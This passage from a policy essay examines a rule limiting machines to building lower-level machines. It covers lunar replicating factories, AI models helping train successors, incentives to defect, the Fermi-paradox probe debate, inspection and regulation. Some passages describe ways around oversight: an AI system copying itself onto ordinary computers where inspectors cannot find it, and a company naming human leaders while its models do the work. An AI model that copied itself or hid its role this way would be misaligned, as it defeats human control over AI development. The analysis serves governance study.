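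On Ellery's schedule for the Moon, one 10-tonne factory that copies itself becomes 1,594,323 factories in six and a half years. Under the rule, with three levels below the top, there would be only 2,627 machines in that time, and only 339 of them could build anything. An operator willing to wait would need more than 53 years to get from one factory to 1.6 million machines.

The other option is to land more factories at the start. The table shows how many it takes to have at least 1,594,323 machines after six and a half years, and how many machines there would be if growth continued for as long again:

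| Levels below the top | Factories to land | Cargo | Machines after 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 607 | 6,070 tonnes | 13 million |
| 6 | 10 | 100 tonnes | 171 million |
| 13 | 1 | 10 tonnes | 148 billion |
| No rule | 1 | 10 tonnes | 2.5 trillion |

The rule becomes much less of a burden as the number of levels rises. With six levels, ten factories are enough, and after 13 years there are still about 15,000 times fewer machines than with free replication. A regulator who knows how large an industry people want, and how soon, could choose a number of levels that allows it with only a modest burden.

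Counting every machine as equal understates the rule's drawbacks. In Ellery's plan every machine is a factory, but with six levels two thirds of the machines cannot build other machines. The operator would also have to design seven kinds of machine instead of one, and send new top-level machines from Earth whenever the old ones wore out.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expresses the economic attraction of self-replication as log Y = β log X + γ log K, where Y is output, X is capital and labour, K is scientific knowledge, and β and γ are weights. Robots replace the labour and build the capital, so Ellery drops the first term and concludes that output depends only on knowledge. The algebra is unsound, because log X becomes a large negative number as X approaches zero, and output would fall to nothing. But the underlying idea is reasonable, since once the first machine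 works, its owner pays for little except raw materials and better designs. Under the lower-level rule, owners would have to keep paying for top-level machines for as long as the industry grows.

Ellery considers self-replicating machines so useful that it is unrealistic to expect people to give them up, and therefore recommends controlling how far the machines spread. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, Ellery goes further and calls them an inevitable economic development. The lunar figures weaken this argument somewhat, because an operator can have a large industry without self-replication. Its main point still holds, however, because someone who can afford one factory but not ten has a strong reason to let it copy itself.

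The rule would do far more harm if it covered living things. Freitas and Merkle point out that people already depend on self-replication for almost all their food, from crops and livestock to the microbes in bread, cheese and beer, and that engineered bacteria have made human insulin since 1982. Industry uses some bacteria as small self-replicating factories. A law based on the rule would have to define "machine" to exclude living things, and engineers might then build their replicators from living cells.

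### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies already use their models to develop stronger ones. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies were assessing themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so neither company's claim is independent evidence.

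If level means general ability, an absolute rule would forbid an AI system from creating a stronger successor but would still allow some common work. For example, developers often train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one. The large model could run that process itself, because the smaller model is weaker, but it could not use the same methods to train its own replacement.

When people direct the work, it is hard to decide who the builder is. Suppose a company's managers order a stronger model, an existing model designs it and writes the training software, and an employee approves each stage. The strict version of the rule for teams counts every machine that helps, so it would forbid this project, but it would also forbid an engineer from using an AI system to find one error in the training software. The looser version counts only the highest-level member of the team. If people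 count as members and rank above all machines, this version permits any successor that a person helps to build, however small the person's part.

A regulator could choose a middle option and treat the AI system as the builder when it leads more than a set share of the work. But no particular share, whether 26% or 50%, marks the point where a tool becomes a builder. A company close to the limit could also get around it by naming an employee as the leader of each project while its models kept doing the same work.

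How much human approval matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to stop runaway replication, approval matters a great deal, because the line of successors ends when people stop approving them. This protection lasts only as long as people can refuse in practice, which is harder if they no longer understand the work or fear that a competitor will go ahead. If the rule is meant to stop machines from building machines more capable than themselves, approval makes no difference, because it doesn't change how capable the successor is.

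### The advantage of breaking the rule

A party that allows replication can overtake one that does not, even if it starts with far fewer factories. Suppose one company lands 100 factories on the Moon and keeps the rule, with three levels below the top, while a rival lands a single factory that copies itself. On Ellery's schedule, the rival has more machines after five and a half years. If the first company lands 10,000 factories instead, the rival overtakes it only three years later than that.

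The advantage is harder to calculate for AI developers, because nobody knows how much a stronger model would speed up work on the next one. A company that believes the speedup is large has the same reason to break the rule, and so does a company that only thinks its rivals believe this.

A party gains a larger share of the ore, the territory or the market by breaking the rule when everyone else keeps it, and falls behind if it keeps the rule when others don't. Each party can therefore have a reason to break the rule even though all of them would prefer that nobody did, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

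The dilemma exists only if a government can gain by breaking the rule. A government that expected its replicators to strip its own territory would have no reason to build them, whatever its neighbours did. Punishment can also remove the incentive, if other governments notice the violation early enough to stop it. So governments are more likely to comply the more dangerous replicators are to the people who release them.

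### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

Astronomers and physicists have argued about this question since the 1980s, as part of a dispute about extraterrestrial life. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), a post on the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, begins with Michael Hart, who asked in 1975 why there are no extraterrestrials on Earth. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended Hart's question to self-replicating probes. A civilisation would have to build only a few, because each would make more from the materials of the star system it reached. Their descendants would visit every other star without needing anything more from the original builders. Tipler estimated that this would take 300 million years, a small part of the Galaxy's age. Because we have found no probes, he concluded that no other civilisation in the Galaxy has existed to send them.

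The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build such a probe. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that exponential growth from one probe could convert the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years, and argued that any species intelligent enough to build one would foresee this and refrain. Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did. Their figure also requires fast travel, because crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in two million years means averaging a twentieth of the speed of light.

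Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, notes that Tipler had conceded the danger of mutation but argued that engineers, unlike natural evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so basic that a mutated probe would never work. Wiley defends this argument with a comparison to cancer. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, while sending a probe to every star in the Galaxy takes about 10^11 replications. Wiley infers that the risk of a runaway line of probes is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, before counting any improvement from good engineering.

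The comparison assumes that a probe is no more likely than a cell to go wrong in each replication, and that probes have defences as good as the body's. Nobody has measured either. A runaway line of probes could also do far more damage than a tumour, harming every inhabited planet it reached rather than one person.

Wiley also distinguishes malicious builders, careless ones, and wise ones who make brilliant probes. In his account, Sagan and Newman were thinking of careless builders and Tipler of wise ones. Wiley sets malicious builders aside because neither side was arguing about them, but a rule that everyone has to keep must also deal with them.

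If civilisations are common, Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if every one of them refrains from sending probes for as long as it is able to build them. A single launch would be enough to fill the Galaxy, so Tipler's conclusion fails only if they all refrain. Ellery lists several reasons for sending probes, including exploration before migration, the advantage of arriving first, and insurance against a disaster at home. Ellery gives only one reason for not sending them, indifference to new knowledge, and argues that it would have to apply to every civilisation. Ellery does not count fear of the probes as a reason because Ellery thinks their usefulness outweighs it, which Sagan and Newman dispute.

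Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that require every civilisation to behave alike. Sagan and Newman's second suggestion, that some civilisations might send out machines to destroy the probes, would not require this. But Kipping cites a model by Duncan Forgan in which such machines generally do little to reduce the number of probes. Hunting down replicators after their release therefore looks like a poor substitute for preventing the release.

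Kipping then calculates how few violations it would take to fill the universe. In the model, each launch starts a sphere that expands at a constant speed u and makes every region it reaches uninhabitable. Suppose that there are n galaxies per unit of volume, that each launches probes at an average rate λ, and that space itself does not expand. After a time T, the expected number of spheres that have reached a given place from other galaxies is

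X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

and the chance that none has is e^(−X). Three of the four powers of T come from the growing volume of each sphere, and the fourth comes from the growing number of launches. To keep the same share of space untouched for twice as long, civilisations would have to make launches sixteen times rarer.

The expansion of the universe slows the spread, and Kipping's main results allow for this. If probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and none set out before the universe was 4.5 billion years old, it would take only one galaxy in a million launching them, or about one star in 100 quadrillion, for them to have filled half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Kipping deliberately leaves out probes that stop, break down or spare inhabited worlds, so these figures apply to the most aggressive kind of replicator.

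Nobody knows whether such restraint has ever occurred. The absence of probes is equally consistent with a galaxy full of careful civilisations and an empty one, so it is no evidence that a rule against replication can be kept. The debate does show that the outcome depends heavily on the worst-behaved party when launches cannot be undone and nobody can intervene. On Earth, governments can watch one another and act before a violation has spread.

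### What inspectors could see

The rule requires any machine built by a robot to be of a lower level than that robot, but an inspector who finds a new machine may not be able to tell what built it. This problem is easiest to solve on the Moon. Under the rule, only people can build top-level factories, and as long as they do so only on Earth, every such factory on the Moon must arrive by rocket. An inspector can compare the number of factories with the landing records and treat any extra factory as a violation. On Earth, the same check would require a register of every factory that people build.

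| Possible violation | What inspectors could observe | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A lunar factory builds another factory | One factory more than the number landed, and its heat | Parts for a second factory among the ordinary products |
| An AI system trains a stronger successor | A large data centre, its chips and its power use | Whether people or an AI system designed the new model |
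| An AI system copies itself | Extra power use, if many copies run at once | The copied files, and a few copies running on ordinary computers |

Factories farther away would be harder to find. Ellery estimates that searching some 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids for machines of roughly human size would need images that show details as small as 10 centimetres, while the best survey of the whole Moon shows details down to only half a metre. Mining might leave large clay deposits that a survey could detect. But a self-replicating factory has to recycle most of its materials, so it would leave less waste than an ordinary mine.

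Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are made by a small number of companies and kept in one or a few places. Governments can trace the chips and measure the electricity they use, which would show that somebody was training a large model but not whether the work broke the lower-level rule. To check that, inspectors would need the company's records of who made which decisions, or access to the project while it was running.

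Copying a finished model leaves much less to observe. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model in the Fudan tests takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and smaller models can run on a personal computer. Inspectors could watch large data centres for unauthorized copies, but nobody could search every computer that could run one. A ban on AI systems copying themselves would therefore depend mainly on controls inside the companies and on catching copies when they try to get money or more computing power.

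### Laws and policies by late 2026

Official texts that mention AI self-replication mostly describe it as a risk without forbidding it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to models that copy themselves or train other models in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own. The binding articles require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not restrict what a model may build.

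China's approach is similar. A national committee on cybersecurity standards released the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the framework allows that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire outside resources, replicate itself and compete with people for control. The framework adds a principle that people must keep ultimate control, but Jiang describes no limit on what an AI system may create.

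In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, lists this with many similar statements by Chinese officials and scientists in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The statements show interest in an agreement on loss of control, but none is specifically about self-replication.

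Company policies tend to set conditions instead of prohibitions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for AI self-improvement at which the company would add safeguards, and listed autonomous replication as a subject that needed more research. Such a policy permits a model to help build a stronger one if the safeguards are good enough. A company can also rewrite its policy when a competitor pulls ahead.

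The Beijing scientists' statement comes closer to a lower-level test than any of these texts do, but it makes an exception for human approval and is not binding.

In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Freitas and Merkle report that the final law called for only one study, on whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. They want national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not "inherently safe". Their prohibition would allow a safe machine to copy itself, so it too is weaker than a rule that lets robots build only lower-level machines.

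The Foresight Guidelines rely partly on commercial pressure. Companies that follow them could get cheaper insurance and access to advanced technology, while those that refuse would find it harder to obtain patents and reach markets. In 2000 Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter, and its chief executive proposed that funding agencies require a pledge from grant applicants. Such pressure can work on a company that needs customers and investors, but it would have little effect on one that expected its factory to multiply a millionfold, and none on a government building replicators in secret.

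### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Freitas and Merkle compare the Foresight Guidelines to the rules that biologists adopted for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. A conference at Asilomar in California followed in 1975, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines. The guidelines bound laboratories that received NIH money, and many companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed them in stages from the end of the 1970s, as laboratories gained experience without the accidents people had feared.

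This is encouraging evidence that competing researchers will accept limits. Dyson thought the Foresight Guidelines "a bit too cautious" but did not object strongly, because people could relax them later in the same way. People may be more willing to support a limit if they expect to drop the parts that prove unnecessary.

Freitas and Merkle quote an account of a stricter precaution, which delayed the use of microbes to clean up pollution for a few years. After Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric engineered a microbe to eat oil, worries about mutant bacteria led Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency to prohibit the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. The delay lasted until scientists had improved oil-eating bacteria by other means. After field tests in 1988, the agency reported that these bacteria removed oil at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods.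 The prohibition was tolerable because scientists found a substitute, much as a lunar operator can replace one self-copying factory with ten that keep the rule.

The DNA guidelines are a weaker precedent when it comes to the incentive to cheat. A laboratory that broke them might publish a result a year early but risked losing its grant, whereas anyone who broke the rule on robots could gain an industry that doubled in size every few months. The NIH also funded much of the research, which gave it leverage over laboratories that no single agency has over AI companies or space programmes.

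Regulators could relax the lower-level rule gradually, allowing one more level at a time and watching what happened. But allowing a machine to copy itself for the first time would remove the limit on generations. A short trial might not reveal the danger, because a self-copying population is at first no larger than one that follows the rule, and many copying errors would appear only in later generations.
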